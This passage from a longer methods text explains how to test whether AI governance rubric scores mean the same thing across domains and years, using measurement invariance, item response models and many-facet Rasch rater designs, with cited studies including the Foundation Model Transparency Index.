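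### Testing one level after another

The standard test fits the factor model to all the domains at once and then adds equality constraints in steps. Because the construct has no natural unit, researchers usually fix the loading of one indicator, the reference, at 1. The configural model estimates everything else separately in each domain, which gives 45 unknowns for five oversight indicators in three domains. Requiring equal loadings adds 8 constraints, since the four remaining loadings must match across three domains. Requiring equal intercepts adds 8 more, and requiring equal error variances adds another 10.

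Each step makes the model fit the data somewhat worse. The chi-square statistic measures the gap between the averages and correlations in the data and those the model implies. If the 8 new constraints are true, chi-square should rise by about 8 by chance, and by more than 15.5 only one time in twenty. A larger rise is evidence against the constraints.

Meredith applied this reasoning to 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men aged about 53. A model with three underlying abilities fit the results well, as long as it allowed some tests to favor one sex among people of equal ability. He then set the error variances equal for women and men. When he also required the three abilities to account for every average difference between the sexes, chi-square rose by 47.78, from 143.27 to 191.05, which is far too large a rise for 8 added constraints to be due to chance.

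One of the tests at fault measured general information, and Meredith thought the cause was almost certainly that the men in the sample had more education.

He also tried combining the two groups and ignoring sex. The analysis then produced a fourth factor that was essentially uninterpretable to anyone who didn't know it represented sex differences. Similarly, a rubric designer who pooled hospital and hiring systems could mistake the difference between hospitals and employers for a new dimension of governance.

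Chi-square has a well-known weakness, which is that it grows with the sample. A discrepancy that raises it by 10 with 200 systems will raise it by about 20 with 400, and so turn from insignificant to significant without becoming any bigger. Many researchers therefore rely on changes in a fit index. The most common is the comparative fit index (CFI):

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi_0^2 - df_0}$$

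The numerator is the model's misfit beyond what chance would produce, and df is the model's degrees of freedom, which increase by one with each constraint. The denominator is the same quantity for a baseline model in which the indicators are unrelated. Researchers commonly accept the new constraints if CFI falls by no more than about 0.01.

The two criteria can disagree. *A multigroup structural equation modeling analysis of students’ perception, motivation, and performance* tested whether measures related to computational thinking work equally well for male and female students:

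| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 267.65 | 160 | 0.977 |
| Metric | 281.60 | 170 | 0.976 |
| Scalar | 351.75 | 185 | 0.966 |

Constraining the loadings to be equal raised chi-square by 13.95 for 10 constraints, which is well within chance. Constraining the intercepts to be equal raised it by 70.15 for 15 constraints, which is more than chance would explain. The study still accepted scalar invariance because CFI fell by 0.01, exactly at the limit. Under another published cutoff, a fall of 0.002, scalar invariance would have been rejected. The study rejected equal error variances on either criterion.

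In *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, Putnick and Bornstein (2016) reviewed published tests and found that studies reporting fit indices of this kind tended to reach higher levels of invariance, possibly in part because the criteria were more lenient. A team testing a governance rubric should therefore choose its cutoff before seeing the data. It should also estimate how many systems would move from pass to fail, because a buyer can't work that out from a chi-square of 70 or a CFI of 0.966.

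### Finding the faulty indicator

When a step fails, researchers look for the indicators responsible, usually with modification indices. Each index estimates how much chi-square would fall if they dropped one constraint. They drop the constraint with the largest index, refit the model, and repeat until the fit is acceptable.

This procedure can flag the wrong indicator. Each index is calculated as if all the other constraints were true, so it becomes unreliable when several indicators are faulty. In simulations that Yoon and Millsap published in 2007, the procedure often flagged sound indicators.

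The choice of reference indicator can cause a similar error. Suppose three indicators each have a loading of 0.8 in hiring, but in lending the first has a loading of 0.4 while the other two stay at 0.8. If researchers use the first as the reference and set its loading to 1 in both domains, the other two appear to have loadings of 1 in hiring and 2 in lending. This hides the difference in the first indicator and makes the other two look faulty. If researchers use the second as the reference instead, only the first looks different, with loadings of 1 in hiring and 0.5 in lending.

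Both descriptions fit the data equally well. Preferring the second assumes that one fault is more likely than two, which is sensible but unproven. Researchers can at least try every indicator as the reference and see which description requires the fewest exceptions. They also need to allow for the number of comparisons, because testing four loadings across three pairs of domains takes 12 tests. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 46%.

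Researchers who have found the faulty indicators can let those differ between domains and keep the rest equal. This is called partial invariance, and Putnick and Bornstein found it in about a third of the tests they reviewed. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, some methodologists think two indicators with equal loadings and intercepts are enough for comparing averages. A few studies have found this insufficient, but more recent simulations support it under a range of conditions.

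Partial invariance is more useful to researchers than to buyers. Researchers can estimate average oversight from a model that corrects for the faulty indicator, but buyers normally use the published score, which still includes it. If a dimension averages five indicators with loadings of 0.8, and one intercept is 0.8 too high in hospitals, the hospital average will be 0.16 too high. Hospital systems could then pass with 0.2 of a level less oversight than hiring systems. To fix this, the rubric's owner would have to drop or rewrite the indicator, or publish adjusted scores.

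### Ordered scores and differential item functioning

The linear model treats scores as continuous, but most rubrics have only a few score levels. For ordered scores, researchers assume an underlying continuous quantity and a set of thresholds. A system gets a 2 when the quantity passes the second threshold and a 3 when it passes the third. These thresholds replace the intercepts. *Measurement invariance across age, gender, ethnicity, and psychopathology*, on a questionnaire about psychotic-like experiences in children, constrained the loadings, thresholds and error variances in turn to be equal across groups. It used a version of the chi-square difference test designed for categorical data, and also used the change in CFI when that test found significant misfit.

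Researchers in educational testing more often use item response theory, which models the probability of each answer. The formula for benchmarks in an earlier section had only a difficulty for each item. A fuller version adds a discrimination, a:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is true oversight, and b, the indicator's difficulty, is the level of θ at which a system has an even chance of passing. Discrimination corresponds to the loading and difficulty to the intercept. An indicator shows differential item functioning when systems with the same θ have different chances of passing in different domains.

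In the invented example, the difficulties are the levels needed to pass, and the discriminations are 2 for hiring and hospitals and 1 for lending.

| True oversight | Hiring | Hospitals | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 32% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 78% | 32% |
| 2.5 | 78% | 96% | 56% |

At every level, hospital systems' odds of passing are about 7.4 times as high as those of hiring systems, a pattern statisticians call uniform differential item functioning. Between hiring and lending it is nonuniform, because the advantage switches from one group to the other at level 1.5. Some common methods test only for a constant advantage. Leitgöb and colleagues describe one that adds a direct effect of group membership on each indicator. It needs fewer cases than a separate model for every group, but in its standard form it assumes equal loadings and would miss a problem like the one in lending.

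Factor models and item response models express much the same requirement. Meredith argues that if a pass means an underlying continuous score exceeds a cutoff, then under standard assumptions the pass curves are the same in every group only if those scores are strictly invariant.

He also explains where the differences may come from. Items often reflect a quality besides the intended one, and if groups differ on that quality, the item will appear biased. An indicator that requires a log of overrides probably reflects record-keeping as well as oversight. If hospitals keep better records, the indicator will favor them. The designer can then decide whether record-keeping belongs in the construct. If it does, the difference is informative and the rubric needs more indicators of record-keeping. If it doesn't, the designer needs to reword the indicator, for example to ask how many of the logged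 overrides corrected an error.

### Comparing many domains at once

Exact equality becomes less plausible as the number of domains grows. Fifty industries make 1,225 pairs, and a small difference within at least one pair would almost certainly cause the strict tests to fail. Leitgöb and colleagues describe several methods that tolerate some differences.

Bayesian approximate invariance assumes that differences between domains are probably close to zero, rather than exactly zero. The researcher might specify that differences in loadings have an average of zero and a variance of 0.01, so about 95% of them should lie within 0.2 of zero. The method works best when there are many small differences that cancel out. If one domain is very different, the method pulls its estimate toward the others and distorts theirs too. The results also depend on the variance the researcher chose, and simulations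 have not established a best value.

The alignment method starts from the configural model, which lets loadings and intercepts differ freely between domains. It then chooses the mean and variance of the construct in each domain that leave as few large differences in loadings and intercepts as possible. As a rule of thumb, it works well when fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ. Like the choice between reference indicators, it assumes that the explanation with the fewest differences is the true one. If most indicators do differ between domains, alignment can produce a simpler solution that is wrong.

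A multilevel model treats the domains as a sample from a larger population of domains. It can estimate how much the intercepts vary and test possible reasons for the variation, such as whether the law in a domain requires override logs. These results would be valuable to a rubric's designers, but methodologists suggest a minimum of 30 to 50 groups, and a study of hiring, lending and hospitals has only three.

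Domains may also form clusters that share intercepts. For example, banking and insurance might share one set, and hospitals and clinics another. Newer methods search for such clusters. Comparisons may be valid within a cluster even if they are not valid between clusters.

### Is invariance necessary?

Full invariance is rare in survey research, and Meredith calls the forms of invariance "idealizations" that nobody can conclusively establish in practice. A designer might reasonably ask whether such a demanding standard is worth applying.

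One reply is that the size of a failure matters more than whether one exists. With a loading of 0.8, an intercept difference of 0.05 changes the oversight needed to pass by only 0.06 of a level, which few buyers would care about. A difference of 0.8 changes it by a full level. Researchers can simulate how many systems would switch between passing and failing given the differences they estimate, and use that number to judge whether the rubric is good enough.

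Some psychologists object more fundamentally, arguing that invariance testing grew out of efforts to make intelligence and employment tests fair to individuals and is often the wrong standard for comparing societies. They say that when the aim is to study how cultures differ, removing everything that works differently between cultures can remove the subject of the study. They propose checking whether group averages relate to other variables as theory predicts.

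Their main example is the General System Justification Scale, eight statements that measure how fair and legitimate people think their society is. Vesper and colleagues tested it in 2022 with data from 30 countries and concluded that comparing country averages was unjustified because the scale lacked scalar invariance. Yet the averages correlate at 0.60 with the World Bank's indicators of how well each country is governed, as the theory predicts. They also correlate with measures of social mobility and well-being.

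The scale may have failed partly because respondents within some countries gave very similar answers. In Serbia, Lebanon and Greece, respondents overwhelmingly rejected the idea that the system was fair, so their answers clustered near the bottom of the scale and left little variation for a factor model to explain. Six countries with more varied answers, including Italy and the United States, reached acceptable scalar invariance as a group.

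Correcting the country averages with the alignment method did not obviously improve them. Their standard deviation shrank from 0.70 to 0.14, and Serbia and Greece ended up slightly above India. The corrected averages also correlated less strongly with governance and social mobility than the raw ones did. These results are a good reason not to apply alignment automatically, but they are weak evidence about how it performs under favorable conditions, because 52% of the loadings and intercepts differed between countries.

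The correlation of 0.60 is convincing evidence that the raw averages contain real information. It doesn't show that the gap between any two countries is accurate, since governance accounts for only 36% of the variation in the averages. A bias could even strengthen the correlation. If well-funded domains have better policy files and cause less harm, a rubric that overrates polished files will predict harm better than it should.

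This alternative also requires many groups and a clear theory, as its proponents admit. With only three domains, a correlation between average oversight and average harm would have to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant.

The critics accept invariance testing for decisions about individuals, which matters most for governance rubrics because a buyer who applies a pass mark is selecting individual systems. The hiring company that fails at level 1.5 can legitimately complain about the hospital system that passes. The critics' objection is stronger against using invariance tests to forbid a broad survey of which industries oversee AI well.

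Researchers also disagree about what counts as bias. One item in surveys of sexual attitudes, on accepting homosexuality, fails both metric and scalar invariance across countries. In Libya, where same-sex relationships are illegal, almost everyone rejects homosexuality. Fischer and colleagues regard the law as a source of bias, because respondents may be unwilling to approve publicly of something illegal, whereas Welzel and colleagues regard it as part of the culture that the survey is meant to describe.

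No statistical test can settle this, because the answer depends on the definition of the construct. Designers of a governance rubric face the same choice over safeguards that exist only because the law requires them, and they should make that choice before testing the rubric.

Comparing predictions is not a safe substitute for testing invariance either. Suppose true oversight averages 1 in hiring and 2 in hospitals, scores are perfectly invariant, and 80% of the variation within each domain is real. A score of 1.5 is above average for hiring, so some of it is probably luck, and the best estimate of the system's true level is

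$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.5 - 1) = 1.4$$

In hospitals the same score is below average, and the best estimate is 2 + 0.8 × (1.5 − 2) = 1.6. The same score therefore predicts different outcomes in the two domains, although the rubric works the same way in both. Meredith notes more generally that strict invariance doesn't imply equal prediction and is usually incompatible with it. A regulator who finds that hospital systems cause less harm than hiring systems with the same score should not immediately conclude that the rubric is biased.

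### What a successful test can miss

Sühr and colleagues call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations, and treat validity as a separate question. For example, a rubric that measured the volume of policy documents equally well in every domain would pass every invariance test, even if it was meant to measure the quality of governance.

A bias that affects all the indicators together can also go unnoticed. The model's equation for the average score on an indicator is

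$$\mu_g = \nu_g + \lambda_g \alpha_g$$

where α is the domain's average level of the construct. Suppose hiring and hospitals both have a true average of 1.5, and all five indicators have loadings of 0.8. The intercepts are 1.0 in hiring and 1.8 in hospitals, so the hospital average is 1.8 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 3.0 on every indicator. But an intercept of 1.0 and a true average of 2.5 would also produce 3.0. The data are identical, and the analysis will report full scalar invariance and a large hospital advantage in oversight.

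The same thing happens with loadings. If every indicator in lending has half the usual loading, the loadings will appear equal and lenders will appear to vary less in their oversight. Invariance tests can detect an indicator that is out of line with the others, but only evidence from outside the rubric can expose a fault that all the indicators share. Such a fault is a realistic possibility because the same designers often write all of a rubric's anchors, and they may have had one kind of organization in mind.

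A successful test also shows invariance only across the groups it compared. Meredith points out that scores can be invariant for one grouping and not for another. A rubric could be invariant between hospitals and hiring overall but still give large hospitals higher scores than small ones whose AI governance is equally good.

Finally, a small study can pass because it had little chance of failing. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, could survey 891 people about AI in lending, hiring and medicine, but the cases for a governance rubric are systems or companies, and each takes far longer to assess. The number needed depends on the size of the difference. Suppose someone knew every system's true oversight and the random error had a standard deviation of 0.6. For an 80% chance of detecting an intercept difference of d, the number of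 systems in each domain would be

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.6}{d}\right)^2$$

Detecting a difference of 0.8 takes only nine systems per domain, but detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 140. Real studies need more systems because they have to estimate true oversight from the other indicators.

With 20 systems per domain, even this ideal study would miss an intercept difference of 0.4 almost half the time, although a difference of that size changes the oversight needed to pass by half a level. The researchers should therefore publish a confidence interval for the difference as well as the test result. If they estimated a difference of 0.1, the 95% interval would run from about −0.27 to 0.47. The difference would not be statistically significant, but hospital systems might still be passing with more than half a level less oversight than hiring systems.

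## Evidence on whether scores carry over between domains and years

One limited search of the preprint server arXiv returned eight results, none of which reported an invariance test of an AI governance or responsible AI rubric across industries or deployment domains. Relevant work may exist in auditing, management or medical journals, and the search did not cover questionnaires about trust in AI or the fairness of AI.

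Researchers score AI governance in very different fields on a single scale. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), for example, uses four levels to rate governance arrangements in fields that include criminal justice and healthcare. It cites V-Dem, a project that measures democracy from experts' ratings, as an example of what testing with several raters can achieve. Even with several raters, someone would still have to check whether the same level represents equally good governance in healthcare and criminal justice.

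### Threat ratings for lending, hiring and medicine

The closest direct test is a survey of public opinion in which Kieslich and colleagues asked 891 members of a German online panel how threatening they found AI. They randomly assigned 296 people to questions about lending, 294 to questions about hiring and 301 to questions about medical treatment. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 (non-threatening) to 5 (very threatening), three for each of four functions (recognition, prediction, recommendation and decision-making). The statements were templates, so "recommend (action)" became recommending a medical treatment in one group and recommending that a bank grant credit in another.

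Random assignment means the three groups of people should differ only by chance, so if a question works differently in one group, the domain is the likely reason. Researchers studying governance can't use this design because they can't randomly assign a company to be a hospital or a bank.

Kieslich and colleagues then tested the levels of invariance in turn:

| What had to be equal in all three domains | Rise in chi-square | Added constraints | p | Result |
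|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings | 26.15 | 16 | 0.052 | Retained |
| Also every intercept | 32.64 | 16 | 0.008 | Rejected |
| Also every intercept except one | 21.31 | 14 | 0.094 | Accepted |
| Also the error variances | 123.12 | 24 | below 0.001 | Rejected |

The test came very close to rejecting equal loadings. A rise of 26.30 would have been enough to reject them at the usual 5% level, so a few more respondents with the same pattern of answers would have changed the result. However, the differences in loadings were probably small. TLI, a fit index similar to CFI, was 0.989 for the model with no equality constraints and 0.988 for the accepted model.

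Partial scalar invariance lets researchers compare average threat between domains, as long as their model allows the one faulty question to differ. The following estimates are in points on the five-point scale, relative to lending:

| Function of the AI | Hiring | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | +0.08 (not significant) | −1.19 |
| Prediction | +0.92 | −0.50 |
| Recommendation | +0.14 (not significant) | −0.76 |
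| Decision-making | +0.33 | −0.13 (not significant) |

The faulty question, one of three on decision-making, asked about AI that "presets" an action. The average score across the three questions was 4.03 for lending and 3.83 for medicine, a gap of 0.19 before rounding. A simple test would have found that gap statistically significant, with a p of about 0.02. In the model that allowed for the faulty question, the gap was 0.13 and p was 0.14. The faulty question therefore produced about a third of the apparent difference between the two domains, and a governance rubric with three indicators per dimension would be just as vulnerable to one faulty indicator.

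The failure of equal error variances matters less for these averages than it would for comparisons between individuals.

Kieslich and colleagues also found that two of the recognition questions partly tracked prediction in the lending group. This may be because the lending group rated AI that identifies creditworthiness or the probability of default, and identifying a probability of default is a prediction. Designers who write one indicator with a blank for the domain could easily make the same mistake.

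Identical wording does not guarantee that scores carry over between domains either. The team asked all three groups how strongly they felt "afraid", "frightened" and "anxious" about AI in their domain. The loading for "afraid" clearly differed across the groups, and the measure still failed the test after the team allowed that question to differ (p = 0.018). They used the measure anyway, acknowledging that it was not optimal.

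The threat scale measures public perception, not the quality of governance. Respondents found AI that recognizes diseases much less threatening than AI that recognizes creditworthiness. They were judging a general kind of use and had no information about any organization's controls, so this result is not evidence that hospitals oversee their systems better than banks do. The study shows that a carefully adapted questionnaire can come close to full scalar invariance across lending, hiring and medicine. The same may not be true of auditors' scores, because auditors look at different evidence in each domain and may hold different professional standards.

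Developers of newer questionnaires about AI in organizations do not always run such tests. In *Measuring AI Leadership*, Akben and Coyne (2026) developed scales for 36 kinds of behavior, including setting ethical limits on AI use and taking personal responsibility for its results. Their summary of the analyses mentions factor structure, convergent and discriminant validity, and links to outcomes such as AI adoption, but no comparison across industries. Such a comparison would have been difficult because the 601 leaders in the validation study were spread over three questionnaires. Dividing them again into three industries would have left about 67 leaders for each analysis of 27 to 51 questions.

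### Personality tests given to language models

Lending and medicine at least had the same kind of respondent. When researchers give human personality tests to language models, the respondents change too, and the tests hold up much less well. As Sühr and colleagues found, a question about being inventive is a much weaker sign of open-mindedness in GPT-4 than in people. Its loadings on conscientiousness and extraversion also differ, being slightly positive in people and negative in GPT-4:

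| Trait | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The question mostly reflects one trait in people, but in GPT-4 it is weakly and about equally related to three. GPT-4 also gave the same answer in all 100 runs to 18 of the test's 60 questions, and the team had to leave these out because a question with no variation cannot correlate with anything. A governance indicator could fail in the same way if every organization in a sector got full marks, for instance because the law there required an override log.

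The method of repeating one prompt is open to criticism. However, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper from much of the same team, also found no invariance between people and models when it used other ways of producing variation, such as telling the model to answer as different characters.

Average scores can hide the problem. Many personality questions come in opposite pairs, where agreeing with one raises the score and agreeing with the other lowers it. A model that answers "agree a little" to everything gets a 4 on half the questions and a 2 on the other half, for an average of 3. In one reference sample, human averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's average would look like an ordinary person's. Likewise, similar average oversight scores for hospitals and recruiters are not evidence that the rubric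 works the same way for both.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes a questionnaire built from scratch for language models. The answers grouped into five factors, including responsiveness, guardedness and verbosity. None of the factors correlated significantly with a human personality trait after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the factors differ from human traits, because with 25 models and 25 comparisons, a correlation would have to reach about 0.59 to be significant, and the largest was 0.53.

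The new questionnaire used both direct questions and imagined scenarios to measure the same quality, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Results from an instrument made for one population can therefore still depend heavily on question format.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that models are also less consistent than people when they retake a test. The comparison is hard to interpret because the paper gives correlations between repeated tests for people (0.72 to 0.93) but variances for models. Some models were fairly stable on some traits.

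These failures do not predict how a governance rubric would perform, because a hospital tool and a hiring tool have much more in common than a person and a language model. Their main lesson for method is that a test will produce a score for almost anything, including a subject to which the construct may not apply.

### Why the average transparency score fell

Comparing scores between years raises the same difficulty as comparing them between domains. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues present as a reversal of earlier progress. They acknowledge that different companies, indicators, reporting methods and models may all have contributed. The scores they publish make it possible to estimate the effect of the changed list of companies:

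| Companies included | Average score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies scored in 2024 | 58 | |
| The nine that the team scored again in 2025, with their 2024 scores | About 55 | About −3 |
| The same nine, with their 2025 scores | 49.2 | −5 to −6 |
| Those nine plus four new companies, 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

Only the third row compares the same companies over time. The five that left the index had averaged roughly 64, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Changes in the list of companies therefore account for about two thirds of the fall.

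Even the drop of five or six points does not measure conduct alone, because the team also changed how it gathered evidence. All nine companies wrote their own reports for the 2024 edition, but the index's researchers had to write the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Across the 2025 edition, reports by the researchers scored about half as high as reports by companies, partly because companies can include facts that no outsider could find, such as how they organize their staff. Companies willing to write a report may also be more open in general. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

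Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average score fell by less than two points, although IBM gained 31 points and Meta lost 29. The drop in the overall average from 58 to 40.7 is therefore a poor guide to how a typical returning company's score changed.

The indicators changed too. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging older ones. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, even if the description was incomplete, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimized for in the later stages of training.

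Other changes made points easier to earn. The team now asks for a company's five largest data sources instead of all of them. It generally gives a point to a company that says it lacks a piece of information and names the organization that has it. The team said it aimed to set a higher standard for several indicators, but the totals alone are not enough to tell whether the new set is harder overall.

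Keeping the indicators constant would not have made scores fully comparable across years. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, yet the average score rose from 37 to 58. In 2024 the team asked companies for reports for the first time, and the companies published new information relevant to an average of 16.6 indicators each. The public did learn more, but scores rose partly because the team asked, and someone who saw only the scores could mistake the rise for a change in how companies normally behave.

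### What common indicators could separate

Wan and colleagues' most controlled comparison keeps the companies and indicators the same, but they give examples rather than an average. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but disclosed no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's assessed model changed from one with open weights to one with closed weights because the company had a different flagship model. A stricter definition can't explain these changes in what companies disclosed or released.

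A full count would be more informative than examples. Nine companies and nine unchanged indicators make 81 company-indicator pairs, and the team could report how many points companies gained and lost across them. This would remove the effects of new companies and new wording. The measure would still be rough, because one lost point lowers a company's total score across the nine indicators by 11 percentage points, and those indicators may not represent the other 91.

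The team could get a better estimate by scoring one year's evidence with both the old and the new indicators. Suppose the nine returning companies averaged 55 in 2024, and their 2025 evidence scored 52 on the old indicators and 49 on the new ones. Three points of the fall would then come from a change in disclosure and three from the change in indicators. The team would have to ask companies both sets of questions in the same year, because a company answering only the 2025 questions may omit something it would have disclosed if asked the 2024 ones.

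An indicator can become easier or harder to satisfy even if its wording stays the same. In 2025 the team gave companies examples of satisfactory disclosures for the first time, and the reports became more standardized. A company might therefore earn a point in 2025 that it would have missed in 2024 with the same practice. Researchers could look for this by checking whether scores on some of the common indicators changed differently from the rest, although with nine companies they could detect only large differences.

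### Usage data and business models

An indicator may also have worked differently for different kinds of business in the 2025 scores. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, and the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks.

The rule on missing information may also have helped. Writer, which sells to businesses, earned all five points for data about how people use its model. Yet Wan and colleagues report that no company gives detailed statistics on the amount of use, one of the five indicators, and that Writer and IBM say they lack key information from the businesses that deploy their models. Writer therefore probably earned at least one of its points by explaining that its customers hold the data. A company that runs its own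 consumer app has the data, so it cannot earn the point that way.

Whether this is unfair depends on the construct the indicator is meant to measure. An honest explanation deserves the point if that construct is a company's candor. But if it is how much the public can learn, Writer's full marks represent less information than those of a company that publishes its figures. The five usage indicators can account for at most five points of the 38-point gap, but a buyer who compares only the usage-data scores could be badly misled.

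### An assurance framework in two organizations

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried out a governance rubric in two very different settings. Under their framework, outside assessors interview people in six roles, from leaders to members of affected communities, and collect data, code and documents. They then grade the process and outcomes at each stage of a system's life on a four-level scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". Kim and colleagues designed the graded categories to apply to any use of AI and to count equally, and they name comparability across systems as one benefit of a standard approach.

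The first trial involved a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where the researchers interviewed four employees. The second involved a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. They also asked six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance to assess the framework.

The interviews uncovered serious problems in both organizations. A leader at the firm said the tagging tool came from the business's eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was technically feasible. At the housing agency, a staff member who would use the tool wanted concrete information about its effects and had no way to get it. This is reasonable early evidence that assessors can learn something from using the framework in different settings.

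The trials are not evidence that a grade would mean the same thing in both settings. The main text gives no grades for either tool and no measure of agreement between assessors who applied the scale. Two researchers found substantial agreement when they separately coded three interview transcripts, but they were identifying themes, not awarding grades. The team also collected no data, models or documents from either organization, so the trials could not properly test the half of the rubric that concerns outcomes.

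Grades would have been hard to compare even if the researchers had published them. The firm had retired the tagging tool, while the agency was still testing the housing tool. The researchers interviewed future users at the agency but none at the firm. They also used the first case to develop the grading scale and added interview questions before starting the second. Because the researchers studied one system in each setting, a difference in grades could have come from the tools, the organizations, the stage of development, the people interviewed or the revised questions.

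Some of the wording may also suit one setting better than the other. One anchor for the highest grade requires that a system "fits into the business model". An assessor can apply that directly to a private firm but has to decide what it means for a public agency that distributes housing assistance. One staff member at the agency found the questions so far from their usual way of thinking that they doubted their answers were helpful, and they did not expect people in need of housing to understand the questions at all.

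Kim and colleagues warn that people in finance and healthcare may understand terms such as "harm" and "data" differently, which could make it harder to apply the framework consistently. They say assessors should be able to rephrase questions and tighten definitions for each organization while preserving the framework's structure. This would probably make the interviews more useful, but two assessors who adapt the questions differently may no longer be using the same instrument.

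## A study design for testing a rubric across domains

Suppose a publisher claims that its rubric's oversight scores, which run from 0 to 3, mean the same thing in hiring, lending and hospitals. A study testing that claim will probably be small, because each audit needs a company willing to open its files to outsiders. The design below uses 60 systems, 20 from each domain, and 18 raters. The scores in the examples are hypothetical.

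### Why separate auditors spoil the comparison

Each domain usually has its own auditors, who know its laws and working habits. Suppose clinicians give the hospital tools an average of 2.6, and employment lawyers give the hiring tools an average of 2.0. Very different facts could produce this gap of 0.6:

| Explanation | Real difference in oversight | Clinicians' extra leniency | Anchors' bias toward hospitals | Gap in scores |
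|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals oversee their tools better | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Clinicians are more lenient | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The anchors favor hospitals | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hospitals are worse but get generous scores | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

More audits of the same kind would not help, because every new hospital score would also come from a clinician. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for a program that analyzes ratings, explains that when groups of raters and cases do not overlap, infinitely many solutions are equally likely. The program prints just one, which a careless user could mistake for a finding.

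Random assignment sometimes solves the problem. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* gives the example of a test with seven essay prompts, where each candidate answers only one. If Mary outscores George, she may be the better writer or may have had the easier prompt. If the organizers assign prompts at random, they can assume that the groups answering each prompt are equally able on average. Researchers can't assign companies to domains at random, but they can decide which raters score which systems.

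Researchers should also choose organizations of similar size and experience in each domain. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, one analyst rated six arrangements for governing AI. The paper acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable systems may have had weaker institutions, so its sample can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of weak institutions. Similarly, a study that compared large hospitals with small recruitment firms couldn't separate the effect of domain from the effect of size.

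### Raters who score in more than one domain

All 18 raters (six clinicians, six employment lawyers and six bank examiners) score the same six systems, two from each domain. Suppose the clinicians give these systems an average of 2.5 and the lawyers give them 2.1. The clinicians are then 0.4 points more lenient, and subtracting this from the original gap of 0.6 leaves 0.2.

The many-facet Rasch model makes this kind of adjustment for every rater at once. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for people taking a test. Applied to a rubric, it becomes

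$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \lambda - \delta - \tau_k$$

where P(k) is the probability that a rater gives a system a score of k on one indicator. The system's true standing is θ, the indicator's difficulty is δ, and the rater's severity is λ. The last term, τ, is the added difficulty of reaching level k rather than the level below.

Suppose a system's standing is 0.5 above an indicator's difficulty, and τ is zero for the step from 1 to 2. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.0, so the rater is 2.7 times as likely to give a 2 as a 1. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, the right-hand side is zero, so the two scores are equally likely. Generalizability theory would estimate how much differences in rater severity contribute to the variation in scores, while this model also corrects each system's result for the severity of the raters who scored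 it.

The model requires enough overlap to connect every rater and system, but not every rater has to score everything. *Judging Plans and Facets* describes a complete essay-grading plan with 1,152 ratings. In *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, Linacre shows that 96 ratings, 8% of the total, could still link the judges, although the results would be imprecise.

DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared ways of assigning raters. When most cases get only one rating, the most precise plan is for all raters to score a common set. Having two raters score every case is more precise still. The study can do both:

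| Systems | Raters for each system | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 shared systems | All 18 | 108 |
| 54 other systems | 2 from the system's own domain | 108 |

Each rater scores 12 systems, and the total of 216 ratings is a fifth of what a complete plan would take. The pairs of raters must keep changing, but *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* warns that raters may ignore the plan and keep the same partner. It advises analyzing the data as soon as the first ratings arrive, while the organizers can still fix the problem.

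The basic model also assumes that a rater is equally strict everywhere. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that this may be unrealistic. For example, a clinician might forgive an employer for something they would not tolerate in a hospital. *DRIVE-T* (2025), which covers tests of chart reading, adds a term for each combination of rater and examinee. The rubric study could add one for each combination of rater and domain, which would show whether a rater's strictness changes between domains more than other raters' does.

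But if all 18 raters expect less of employers, none will look unusually lenient, and the model will attribute the higher hiring scores to better oversight. To detect this shared leniency, researchers need cases from different domains in which they know the evidence is the same.

### Case files that differ only in the stated use

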